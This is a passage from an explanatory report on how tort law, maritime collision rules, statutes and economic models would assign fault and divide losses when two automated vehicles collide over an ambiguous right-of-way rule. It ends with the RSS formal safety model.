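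If an innocent passenger in B suffers the $100,000 loss, a further rule determines how much the passenger can collect from each side. Under *joint and several liability*, the passenger can collect the full amount from either side, and whichever pays can then seek the other's share, a claim lawyers call contribution. If A's owner is bankrupt, B's owner pays $100,000 for 40 percent of the fault. Under *several liability*, each side owes only its own share, so with A's owner bankrupt the passenger would get $40,000 from B and lose the rest. In Texas, which combines the two, a defendant more than 50 percent responsible is liable for the whole loss, so the passenger could collect $100,000 from A but only $40,000 from B.

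In *Edmonds v. Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court applied joint and several liability to a dockworker's injury aboard a ship. The jury had valued the injury at $100,000 and put 10 percent of the fault on the worker, 70 percent on the employer and 20 percent on the shipowner. Because a federal compensation scheme shielded the employer from the suit, the shipowner owed $90,000, everything except the worker's share. Among automated vehicles, the rule would matter most in a crash between a large company's robotaxi and a machine whose owner has little money or insurance.

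### A driver with priority who could have stopped

B had the better claim under the statute but still carries 40 percent of the fault. Traffic codes generally specify which driver must yield, but the other driver must still take ordinary care. English judges reached the same result in *Davies v. Mann* (1842), where a man had carelessly left his donkey on a public road with its forefeet tied and a wagon ran it over. He still recovered the donkey's value because the wagon driver could have avoided it by going at a sensible pace.

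American courts developed the doctrine of last clear chance, which let a careless claimant win if the defendant had the final opportunity to prevent the harm. The doctrine made contributory negligence less harsh. States that compare fault have mostly dropped it as a separate doctrine, but juries there consider a missed chance to stop when they set each side's percentage of fault.

Whether B could have stopped depends partly on its speed, braking and reaction time. In an invented but realistic example, B is traveling at 30 mph (13.4 meters per second) and can brake at 6 meters per second squared. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20 meters before braking and 15 more while braking, about 35 in all. Software that reacts in half a second needs about 22 meters to stop.

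| When A enters, B is | Distance | Attentive person stops? | Software stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds away | 40 m | Yes | Yes |
| 2 seconds away | 27 m | No | Yes |
| 1 second away | 13 m | No | No |

If B has three seconds to react and keeps going because the statute gives B priority, B has chosen to crash. If B has only one second, that priority is a strong defense, unless B should have approached the crossing more slowly. The middle row of the table becomes important once software is driving.

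### What ships owe each other

Mariners have faced this problem longer than drivers have, and their rules are more precise. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (1972) divide duties between a *give-way vessel* and a *stand-on vessel*. When two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. It must act early and substantially to keep well clear, and should avoid passing ahead of the other ship if it can.

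The stand-on vessel has priority, but its duties change as the ships close:

1. At first it must keep its course and speed.
2. It may maneuver as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must maneuver once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel cannot prevent a collision on its own.

The give-way vessel keeps its duty throughout. A separate rule adds that following the regulations excuses nobody who neglects the ordinary precautions of seamanship.

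A ship with priority must hold its course because the other ship has to plan around it. Road law has no close equivalent, since a driver with priority may slow down, stop or wave someone through. In the Las Vegas crash, the Zoox robotaxi had priority over the car turning across its lanes, but it steered toward the place where that car stopped to let it pass. Under the maritime rule, the robotaxi would have kept its lane and speed until it was clear that the driver was not giving way, and the driver's decision to stop would probably have prevented the collision. The software would still have had to judge whether the driver was giving way.

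The regulations also include rules for cases of doubt, which traffic codes mostly lack. A ship unsure whether there is a risk of collision must assume there is, and a ship unsure whether it is overtaking another must assume it is and keep clear. A similar rule would make an unmarked crossing safer, provided it required only one of the two vehicles to wait.

Ships still collide when it is unclear which rule applies. In 2015 the container ship *Ever Smart*, leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates, hit the tanker *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting to enter the channel. English courts at first applied the rule for narrow channels and put 80 percent of the liability on *Ever Smart*. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the crossing rules governed, which made *Alexandra 1* the give-way vessel. A judge then divided the liability again and still put 70 percent on *Ever Smart*,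 giving more weight to how each ship had been handled, including its lookout and speed, than to which ship had priority.

### From equal halves to proportionate fault

Admiralty courts also tried a simpler rule, equal division, which they eventually abandoned. A court added the two ships' damage together and made each owner bear half. *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co.* (1975), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, recounts the rule's history. Most commentators trace it to the Laws of Oléron, a sea code of about 1150 that treated some collisions as a shared misfortune. By the early 19th century, English courts were applying it whenever both ships were at fault, however unequally, and the U.S. Supreme Court adopted it in 1855.

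An invented example shows why judges came to dislike dividing the loss equally. Ship X is 10 percent at fault and has $10,000 of damage. Ship Y is 90 percent at fault and has $190,000 of damage. If the owners split the $200,000 total equally, each bears $100,000, so X pays Y $90,000. If they split it in proportion to fault, X bears $20,000 and pays Y only $10,000.

Another American rule could make this worse. Under *The Pennsylvania*, the owner of a ship that had broken a statutory rule had to bear half the damage unless they proved that the violation could not have been one of the causes. The owner of the vehicle with the dead tail lamp at the start of this report would have had to prove that the lamp could not have contributed to the collision. Courts sometimes avoided equal division by ignoring a minor fault when the other ship's was glaring, but that let a slightly careless owner pay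 nothing.

Most maritime nations switched to proportionate fault under the 1910 Brussels Collision Convention. Article 4 makes each ship liable in proportion to its fault, with equal shares if the faults are equal or nobody can establish their degree. The United States did not join. According to the Supreme Court, the Senate objected to a poor translation and to the effect on cargo owners, who could no longer have recovered their full loss from the ship that was not carrying their goods.

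The case that ended equal division in the United States involved only one ship. On a windy night in December 1968, the tanker *Mary A. Whalen* ran aground outside New York Harbor, near a breakwater whose Coast Guard light was out. Its captain had turned without establishing his position, although he had a chart, a searchlight and radar. The trial court put 75 percent of the fault on the ship and 25 percent on the Coast Guard, but split the damages equally because precedent required it. The Supreme Court unanimously replaced that rule with division in proportion to fault. On a loss of $100,000, the shipowner would recover $25,000 instead of $50,000.

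Defenders of equal division had argued that it was easy to apply and encouraged people to settle. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that it encouraged settlement, since an owner who was only slightly at fault had a strong incentive to go to trial in the hope of paying nothing. The Court noted that marine injury cases already used comparative negligence, and that fewer than 10 percent of those that ended in fiscal 1974 had reached trial.

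The Court kept equal division where the parties are equally at fault or where nobody can fairly measure the difference. An unclear rule could make this exception common. If A and B each had a good reason for their reading, a court may be unable to rank their mistakes and may divide the loss equally. But under the 1910 Convention, each side bears its own loss if the collision was accidental or its cause remains in doubt. If B lost $100,000, its owner would recover $50,000 if the court treated the two misreadings as equal faults, but nothing if it treated neither as a fault.

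### When the driver is software

Now suppose A and B are robotaxis from different firms. A claimant can argue that the software was a defective product, or a court can judge the driving as if a person had done it.

Greenberg Traurig describes three kinds of product claim: a design defect, such as an algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians will do; a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor; and a failure to warn users of the system's limits. A went first because its developer built it to follow local custom, so B's owner would have to claim a design defect. Dickinson explains that design claims have drifted toward negligence and that the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, even though product liability has a reputation for being strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault.

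At the crossing, the alternative design might be software that yields whenever custom and statute conflict. The claimant's experts would have to show that it would have prevented the crash without causing worse problems elsewhere, such as standoffs with other cautious cars. They would need the developer's code, training data and test results. On a $100,000 claim, their fees could use up most of the award.

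Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, argues that product liability should keep its usual role but should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. As an alternative, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes a statute that creates a "Computer Driver," a legal fiction that can be negligent. If the Computer Driver takes less care than people would expect of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances, it is negligent and the manufacturer pays. This reasonable-driver standard is more demanding than an average-driver standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

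The proposal also sets a period after the software hands over control during which a human driver cannot be at fault, so that the human does not take the blame for a situation the software created. Another motive for the proposal is constitutional. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that calling the software a driver keeps decisions about liability with the states.

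Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, reaches a similar test from the opposite starting point. He assumes that suppliers are already strictly liable for what autonomous machines do, and worries that this discourages machines that are safer than people. He proposes that a supplier be liable only for negligence if it proves that its system is safer on average than a person. The court would then examine what the computer did rather than how its maker designed it. If a company predicted one death per 200 million miles and claimants showed that the actual rate was one per 50 million, the company could become strictly liable again. The supply chain would still pay any judgment.

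Under Abbott's test, a system could qualify even if it was bad at avoiding one kind of crash. His example is a car that is safer overall but hits more white cars. A fleet that drove well among people but kept colliding with other firms' robotaxis would presumably qualify too, though its supplier would still be liable for each negligent act.

Abbott expects a further change once computers are safer than people and practical to use. Courts would then compare human drivers with a "reasonable computer," and eventually compare computers with each other. In the middle row of the braking table, B has two seconds' warning, which is enough time for its software to stop but not for an attentive person to. On Widen and Koopman's human benchmark, B seems to have done enough, unless a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. On Abbott's later standard, B would be negligent if other computers would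 have stopped.

Both proposals make the crossing case cheaper to argue, because the evidence is mainly what the two cars did and when. They are less useful for deciding which car should have waited, because an attentive, unimpaired human might follow either the custom or the statute. Comparing computers with each other could also give the largest fleet too much influence. If most of a city's robotaxis ran one company's software, the way that software behaves at unmarked crossings might become the standard of reasonable conduct for everyone. A court could reject that standard, as Hand did with the tugboats, but it would need another reason to prefer one reading of the rule.

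### Whether existing law is enough

Dickinson argues that courts need no new law to handle these cases. When elevators were new, judges applied ordinary principles of reasonable care to them, while legislatures passed detailed rules that soon looked outdated or silly. He expects statutes written for AI to age just as badly. Negligence and product liability law already cover careless people and defective machines, and judges have centuries of practice in adapting both.

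He concedes that some crashes will strain these tools. A car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, and nobody may be able to tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems was responsible. Even then, he sees several options in existing law:

- Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance.
- They could impose strict liability without proof of fault, as they already do for manufacturing defects.
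- They could use *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. The defendant then has to show that it took enough care.
- They could adopt the law professor Mihailis Diamantis's test, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AIs doing the same task.

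The argument is persuasive for a crash with one automated vehicle. In litigation over Toyotas that accelerated suddenly, a federal court let claims proceed even though the claimants' expert could not identify the exact software bug. A collision between two automated vehicles is harder to fit into the list. *Res ipsa loquitur* works best when only the defendant's carelessness could explain the accident, and at the crossing, A and B could each blame the other. Diamantis's test could clear both. If each fleet causes one crash per million miles and the average for all drivers is four (invented figures), both count as reasonable even when they hit each other. A court could avoid this by defining the task narrowly, as crossing an unmarked intersection in front of another robotaxi, but it would have little data on such crossings.

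Strict liability establishes whom an injured passenger can sue, but if both companies are strictly liable, it does not settle how they should divide the damages.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that existing tort law falls short because it assumes that harm comes either from a tool that a person controls or from a person who can be held responsible, and modern AI is neither. Its independence hides the human choices behind it, and those choices are even harder to trace when several systems interact. Without making AI a legal person, they would have courts examine three observable features of a system: its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety mechanisms as a stand-in for the standard of care. A causal graph would then connect these features to the developers, operators and users who shaped them.

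They probably overstate the problem for two robotaxis, because each car usually belongs to one company that built, tested and runs it, so it is fairly clear who should answer for it. Their proposal is still useful as a guide to evidence. Zoox could trace its Las Vegas crash to an overconfident prediction because it had records of what the software predicted. With similar records from A and B, a court could see whether either car's software had accounted for the possibility that the other would apply the rule differently. That would be more direct than asking what a programmer had in mind, as Singapore's courts did in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trades between programs.

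Neither side of this debate has much case law to draw on. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, a motorcyclist sued for ordinary negligence after a collision with a self-driving test car in San Francisco. The case settled, so no court decided whether software could be a negligent driver. As of May 2026, some American courts had imposed strict liability for automated driving, according to Greenberg Traurig, but no legislature had adopted either strict liability or a "reasonable computer driver" standard.

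### What the new statutes settle

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on May 20, 2024, according to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes to require only that they be as safe as those drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines with better sensors and faster reactions, but the department preferred one that matched draft international rules and would not delay deployment.

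One of the draft's ten principles is that vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules. Another is that they should behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand. These conflict wherever local custom differs from the written rule. At a crossing like the one in the running case, B could cite the first and A the second. Participants in the department's workshops also found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

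Ministers will use the principles mainly to decide whether to authorize a vehicle and to assess the fleet's performance each year, not to test fault, though the Department for Transport says they could also inform penalties after a crash. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then pursue anyone else who is liable. After a crash between two firms' vehicles, an injured passenger could therefore claim from either insurer. The insurers would have to divide the cost under the general law of contribution, which leaves a court to decide what is just given each side's responsibility, but neither Act specifies how to compare two pieces of software.

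The European Union has concentrated on defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, while earlier ones stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. If both products were defective, an injured passenger could hold each manufacturer liable for the full loss, and neither could reduce what it owed the passenger by blaming the other.

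The directive does much less to settle claims between the companies. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so B's owner could not use it to recover the cost of a wrecked robotaxi. National law governs how the companies divide any damages they both owe. It is unclear when a failure to anticipate another firm's reading of a rule makes a car defective. The test is whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a judge could reasonably decide that people are entitled to expect robotaxis to cope with each other. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

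National law can fill some of this gap without deciding who misread the rule. German road traffic law makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for injuries and damage from its operation. When two vehicles collide, it divides the loss between their keepers according to the circumstances, especially how far each vehicle caused the damage. A court can therefore split the cost of the crossing crash even if it finds no fault in either program. It still has to estimate how much each car contributed, which is difficult when the crash happened only because both cars went.

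Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car may send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance (California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The DMV then investigates. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (The Washington Times, 2026).

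The department has considerable power over permits. In November 2026 it banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban is a strong response to one company's repeated conduct in situations where the right behavior is fairly clear.

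A notice is less suited to the crossing crash. An officer who saw the crash could send one to A's manufacturer for failing to yield, to B's for driving into a car already in the intersection, or to neither. In any case, no money would pass between the companies, so B's owner would still have to sue for its $60,000 under California's ordinary rule of comparative negligence, and the jury would have to work out the 60/40 split itself.

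## Which liability rule gives the makers of agents reason to take care?

A 60/40 split determines who pays for a crash that has already happened. Economists who study accident law are more interested in how the prospect of such a split affects what companies do beforehand. In their standard model, each side of a possible accident takes only the precautions that save it more than they cost. The best rule minimizes the combined cost of crashes and precautions. A rule that compensates people fairly can still fail that test if it does little to prevent future crashes.

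### Two fleets and one precaution

Suppose two robotaxi fleets each lose 50 when their cars collide. Either fleet can train its software to slow down wherever local custom and the statute give priority to different vehicles, which costs the fleet 2. The chance of a crash is 10 percent if neither fleet takes this care, 7 percent if one does and 4 percent if both do. (The numbers are invented, and the probabilities are far higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic simple.)

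Each fleet's precaution costs 2 and cuts the expected loss by 3, so the fleets' combined expected cost falls from 10 if neither takes care to 9 if one does and 8 if both do.

If each fleet bears its own loss, however, neither takes care. The precaution still lowers the chance of a crash by three percentage points, but a fleet with only 50 at stake would pay 2 to save an average of 1.5. Dividing the total loss of 100 equally, as admiralty courts once did, gives the same result because each fleet still bears 50. An equal split lets each fleet pass on half of the harm that its own carelessness adds, even if the split seems fair when both programs misread an unclear rule.

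The table shows one fleet's expected cost under four rules, including the cost of the precaution. Where fault is clear, if only one fleet was careless, it pays for all the losses, and otherwise each fleet bears its own.

| Rule | Other fleet careful: take care / don't | Other fleet careless: take care / don't | Who takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bears its own loss, or an equal split | 4 / 3.5 | 5.5 / 5 | Neither |
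| Clear fault, careless fleet pays all | 4 / 7 | 2 / 5 | Both |
| Court's finding is a coin flip | 4 / 3.5 | 5.5 / 5 | Neither |
| Each bears its own loss and pays the other's to the state | 6 / 7 | 9 / 10 | Both |

When the norm is so ambiguous that a court is equally likely to rule either way, a fleet has an even chance of paying 100 or nothing. Its expected payment is 50 whether or not it was careful, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no additional reason to take care.

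A court can do better than this without being very accurate. Let *q* be the probability that it blames the right fleet when only one was careless. Next to a careful rival, a careless fleet expects to pay 7*q*, while a careful one expects to pay 4. Care is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent, and the threshold is the same next to a careless rival. The same threshold applies if juries divide the loss predictably and companies care only about averages. If juries reliably put 60 percent of the loss on the careless fleet, both fleets would take care, but at 55 percent neither would. The threshold rises with the cost of care, reaching 70 percent for a precaution that costs 2.9.

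### Too much care as well as too little

A company often doesn't know exactly where a court will draw the line but does know that extra caution improves its chances. Calfee and Craswell showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) that this uncertainty can lead to too much care. That working paper preceded their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

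Their model has a defendant choose a level of risk *x*, which causes expected harm *L*(*x*) to others. *F*(*x*) is the probability that the court will find that level too risky and make the defendant pay for the harm. At the socially best level *x\**, the defendant's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − *F*(*x\**)] *L*′(*x\**) − *F*′(*x\**) *L*(*x\**).

The term before the minus sign is the added harm the defendant expects not to pay for, and it encourages carelessness. The term after it is the cost of becoming more likely to lose in court, and it encourages caution. If the second term is larger, the defendant takes more care than is worthwhile.

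In an example with invented numbers, a company chooses low, medium or high caution, and medium is best for society as a whole. Under a clear standard, the company is liable only if it falls below medium. Under a blurred standard, its chance of being liable is 90 percent at low caution, 50 percent at medium and 10 percent at high. If a coin flip decides liability, the chance is 50 percent at every level.

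| Caution | Cost of caution | Expected harm to others | Total cost | Company's cost: clear standard | Blurred standard | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | **5** |
| Medium | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 | **2.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| High | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | **5** | 7 |

The company chooses medium caution under the clear standard, high under the blurred one and low under the coin flip. Under the blurred standard, moving from medium to high caution costs the company 2 and reduces harm by only 1, but makes it much less likely to be found liable.

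When defendants sometimes escape liability, the textbook remedy is to raise damages in proportion, so a company with a 50 percent chance of paying would owe double. This works for the coin flip, where doubling makes medium caution cheapest. Under the blurred standard, doubling makes high caution even more attractive, and a court would have to cut damages to just under 80 percent of the harm to bring the company back to medium caution. Calfee and Craswell find more generally that the right multiplier can be less than one. They also show that a court's errors need not cancel out, even if it is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Comparative fault has the same problem, because a defendant's share of the loss falls as its conduct improves.

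An overly careful robotaxi might yield whenever priority is in doubt. This protects the company in court but causes standoffs, for which it rarely owes damages. An unclear right-of-way rule could therefore lead the company to make its software too cautious at crossings where hesitation looks good to a jury, and not cautious enough where verdicts seem random.

### Paying the state for the other side's loss

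The last rule in the two-fleet table is modeled on a proposal by the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell. His *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2020) assumes that all vehicles are autonomous and that each accident involves two of them.

Shavell begins with a flaw in strict liability. If A and B each suffer $25,000 of damage and must compensate each other, the payments cancel and each ends up $25,000 worse off, as they would with no liability at all. Suing manufacturers instead doesn't help. They would recover the expected payments from their customers, probably through a fee per mile, while the customers received compensation for their own losses. Strict liability would not make manufacturers more careful either, because without it, buyers who bear their own losses already want safer cars, and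 Shavell shows that this market pressure is just as strong.

Shavell's solution is to have each side bear its own loss and pay the state for the other's. In his example, an accident costs each side $50,000, the full harm to both. A and B meet 50 times a year, with a 0.3 percent chance of an accident each time. Spending another $1,000 on A's car would reduce that chance to 0.25 percent and prevent 0.025 accidents a year. The expected saving is $1,250, so the improvement is worth buying. Under ordinary strict liability A would save only $625 and wouldn't buy it, whereas under Shavell's rule A would save the full $1,250.

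The rule also affects how much people travel. Another 1,000 miles by A would cause $750 of expected harm, of which A would otherwise bear $375. A negligence rule can make manufacturers build safe cars, but a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm its cars still do to others, so its customers travel too much. Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, notes that Shavell made this argument for strict liability in 1980. Shavell's later article shows that strict liability loses this advantage when the same parties both cause and suffer the harm, unless the damages go to someone else.

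This rule suits ambiguous norms because nobody has to decide which car had priority. The state only needs to know that two vehicles collided and how much damage each suffered. Shavell adds that courts are poorly placed to judge choices such as whether sensors should detect black ice, whereas a company that pays for all the harm has reason to get every such choice right.

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) reasonably objects that the money goes to the state instead of to faultless victims, who then have no reason to sue. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves more cheaply than the tort system can compensate them. That is convincing for a company with a wrecked robotaxi, but less so for an injured passenger who has no insurance.

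Shavell's rule is harder to administer because there is no claimant. A victim who expects payment reports the crash and documents the damage, but under this rule neither side gains by doing so. Shavell expects vehicles' electronic records to reveal accidents, and would require the vehicles' systems to report them. The records would probably reveal a serious crash, but a scrape in a private parking lot would be easier to miss. The state would also have to value the damage, and both companies would want a low figure.

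The companies could also collude. Shavell acknowledges that two fleets have an incentive to hide a crash, since together they would avoid paying 100 in the earlier example. He also assumes that the two sides are strangers who choose their precautions separately, but a few fleets that meet every day in the same city are not strangers. Waymo and Serve, for example, were in touch after their collision in Los Angeles. If two fleets planned together under Shavell's rule, they would count each crash as costing 200, because each pays 100. They would then spend up to 6 on precautions that prevent only 3 of harm.

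The rule also doesn't specify when a car should go. In the two-vehicle game at the start of this report, raising each vehicle's crash loss from 10 to 20 would reduce crashes from 1 encounter in 36 to 1 in 121, but standoffs would rise from 69 to 83 percent of encounters. The payments might encourage companies to agree on a shared convention, which would help more than caution alone.

### When one company owns both cars

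A company that owns both cars counts both losses even without a liability rule. In the two-fleet example, it would spend 4 on precautions to reduce its expected loss from 10 to 4. Waymo was in this position after two of its cars collided in Phoenix.

In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Di, Chen and Talley (2019) assume a single manufacturer, which bears the entire loss when two of its vehicles crash, so their rule for dividing losses has no effect on those crashes. They leave competition among manufacturers to future work, although the division would matter most in that case.

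The two-fleet example extends to fleets of different sizes. Assume that each company bears its own losses and that its software treats all automated cars alike. If a share *s* of the automated cars that a company's cars meet are its own, the precaution saves the company 1.5 + 1.5*s* per car on average. This exceeds the cost of 2 once *s* passes one-third, so a company with a dominant fleet would take care voluntarily, but its small rivals would not. If the software could recognize its own fleet's cars, the company would save money by taking care only around those.

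Even a single owner counts only the losses it bears. When Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets during the power cut, much of the loss fell on other people trying to get through.

### Adding people to the models

Most automated vehicles still share the road with people, who can also take care. Di and colleagues study this with a game in three layers. A lawmaker sets standards of care, the manufacturer decides how much to spend on sensors, and human drivers choose how carefully to drive. After a crash, each side's share of the loss depends on the standard it had to meet, σ, divided by the care it took, *c*:

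share of *i* = (σᵢ/cᵢ) / (σᵢ/cᵢ + σⱼ/cⱼ).

If both sides are held to the same standard of care and their levels of care were 2 and 3, the less careful side pays 60 percent of the damages. That share would be just enough to induce care in the two-fleet example.

In the main simulation, the manufacturer makes its automated cars safer as they spread, until they make up about 70 percent of traffic. People respond by driving less carefully around them than around other human drivers, but crashes and total costs still fall. Once automated cars exceed half of traffic, the best law holds them to a stricter standard than people. Below half, it holds people to the stricter standard, and the crash rate is slightly higher than under equal standards because the lawmaker is also trying to limit spending on precautions. These turning points depend on the chosen formulas and are not forecasts. In the model,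 giving automated cars their own lanes can increase crashes while they are still a minority, because the manufacturer no longer has to worry about its cars hitting human drivers and buys cheaper sensors.

Talley's *Automatorts* (2019), a preliminary draft, looks more closely at what care means for software. In its model, an automated vehicle might injure a person, such as a pedestrian. Before the vehicle goes on the road, its designer pays to prepare it for some share of the ways an accident could arise. The vehicle avoids every accident it is prepared for and behaves erratically in the rest. Talley concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether the software was careful in the moment, and that courts should judge the design instead. Widen and Koopman's "Computer Driver" takes the opposite approach.

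If the designer never pays for accidents, it has no reason to make the vehicle safer. If it always pays, pedestrians have no reason to be careful, and the designer spends too much to compensate for their carelessness. Negligence rules can lead both sides to take the right amount of care, but sometimes only if the court awards more than the victim's loss. The larger award is needed because a better vehicle also spares pedestrians some effort, a benefit the designer would otherwise ignore. Suppose the loss is 100, the pedestrian's caution costs 1 per encounter, and the remaining chance of an accident is 5 percent. Talley's formula divides the cost of caution by the chance of an accident (1/0.05 = 20) and adds the result to the loss, making the award 120.

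Another company's reading of a right-of-way rule could count as one of the situations to prepare for. But Talley assumes that preparation removes the danger completely, and one designer cannot ensure this when the outcome also depends on the other car's software. Two companies might each prepare for the crossing and still choose incompatible responses.

Guerra and colleagues propose *manufacturer residual liability*. A negligent operator or victim pays for the accident, and if neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays. In their model, operators and potential victims take the right amount of care because they can then avoid paying. The manufacturer bears the remaining losses, so it invests in research until another dollar of research would prevent only a dollar of harm. People use the robots too much unless the manufacturer can charge for use, for example by the mile. The manufacturer also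 has reason to record what operators do, since proof of their negligence would free it from paying. Such records could settle disputes but could also help a company blame a person who had little real control.

The model requires a human operator with at least some control, so it excludes fully autonomous robots. *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) brings this work together in a single chapter. If two driverless cars crash and no person was careless, the rule makes both manufacturers liable. Splitting the damages equally between them would recreate the weak incentive in the two-fleet example.

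### Paying the injured without finding fault

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose compensating people for injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles without asking who was at fault. Manufacturers would finance a compensation fund, which would replace ordinary lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* briefly defends the plan by comparing it to workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without requiring them to prove that their employer was careless. The article concedes that workers' compensation has flaws but says hardly anyone wants to return to lawsuits.

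The plan suits crashes caused by ambiguous norms particularly well. An injured passenger could collect without hiring experts to compare two companies' code or waiting for a court to decide whether custom or the statute should have prevailed. For someone with medical bills, that is a considerable advantage over both negligence law and Shavell's rule.

Its effect on safety depends on how the fund charges manufacturers. If two fleets split the cost of each crash equally, each has 50 at stake in the earlier example, and neither takes care. If they pay according to fleet size regardless of their crashes, they have even less reason to take care. In a related criticism, Shavell says the legal literature, including Abraham and Rabin's article, overlooks the need for each side to face the total harm.

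The two ideas could be combined. Suppose the entire loss of 100 in the example comes from injuries to passengers. The fund could charge each fleet the full 100, pay the passengers 100 and give the remaining 100 to the state. Both fleets would then have reason to take care, and the passengers would have reason to report the crash. A collision between two empty robotaxis would still be easy to hide, because nobody outside the companies would have a claim.

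## Can fault be defined in advance by a formula?

Some engineers would rather define the standard of care mathematically in advance than leave courts to judge driving after a crash. A car's software could then check its driving against the standard as it drives, and an investigator could run the same check on the car's records afterward. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a formal interpretation of the duty of care in tort law.

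They accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car on a busy highway with others ahead, behind and on both sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims lower, at a car that never causes a crash. It rests on five informal principles:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave enough room when moving into another lane.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
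4. Drive more cautiously where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

### Danger, response and responsibility

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways for their speeds. Two cars side by side in neighboring lanes are close lengthwise, but they are in no danger until one drifts toward the other.

The *proper response* is what each car must do once a situation becomes dangerous, and it depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car has come too close behind another, it must brake after a short response time, and the car in front must not brake harder than a set limit. If two cars side by side have drifted too close, both must stop moving sideways toward each other. A car is *responsible* for a crash if it did not make its proper response.

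Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove that no crash can occur if every car complies. The cars start at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response restores it, or stops the cars closing on each other, before they touch. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment in the drive. So if two cars collide in full view of each other, at least one of them failed to respond properly and is responsible.

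The second claim has an exception, which the three authors concede. Suppose a yellow car follows a red one at a safe distance. The red car swerves around a stopped blue car at the last moment, and the yellow car has no room to swerve and hits the blue car. RSS allowed the yellow car to assume that the red one could stop for anything ahead, so the yellow car is not responsible. The red car got too close to the blue one but hit nothing, and the authors find it unclear whether anyone can blame it. Their proof that there are no crashes if everyone follows the rules still holds when views are blocked. But a crash then proves only that somebody on the road broke the rules, not necessarily either of the cars that collided.

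In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model's logic, Hasuo (2022) proves that a car following at the required distance will not hit the one ahead. He notes that the claim that such a car has behaved responsibly is not strictly a theorem, because the model's five principles are informal. He still concludes that a vehicle that respects them is not responsible for a crash, and he sees this as a major attraction for manufacturers, who now face liabilities they cannot predict.

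### Thirty meters, safe and unsafe

The safe following distance comes from imagining the worst that the rules allow. The front car brakes as hard as it may. The rear car takes its full response time to react, accelerates as hard as it may during that time, and then brakes only as hard as it must. The gap has to cover the difference between the distances the two cars travel before stopping:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

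Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, and *a* is the maximum acceleration. The rear car must brake at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car may brake at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

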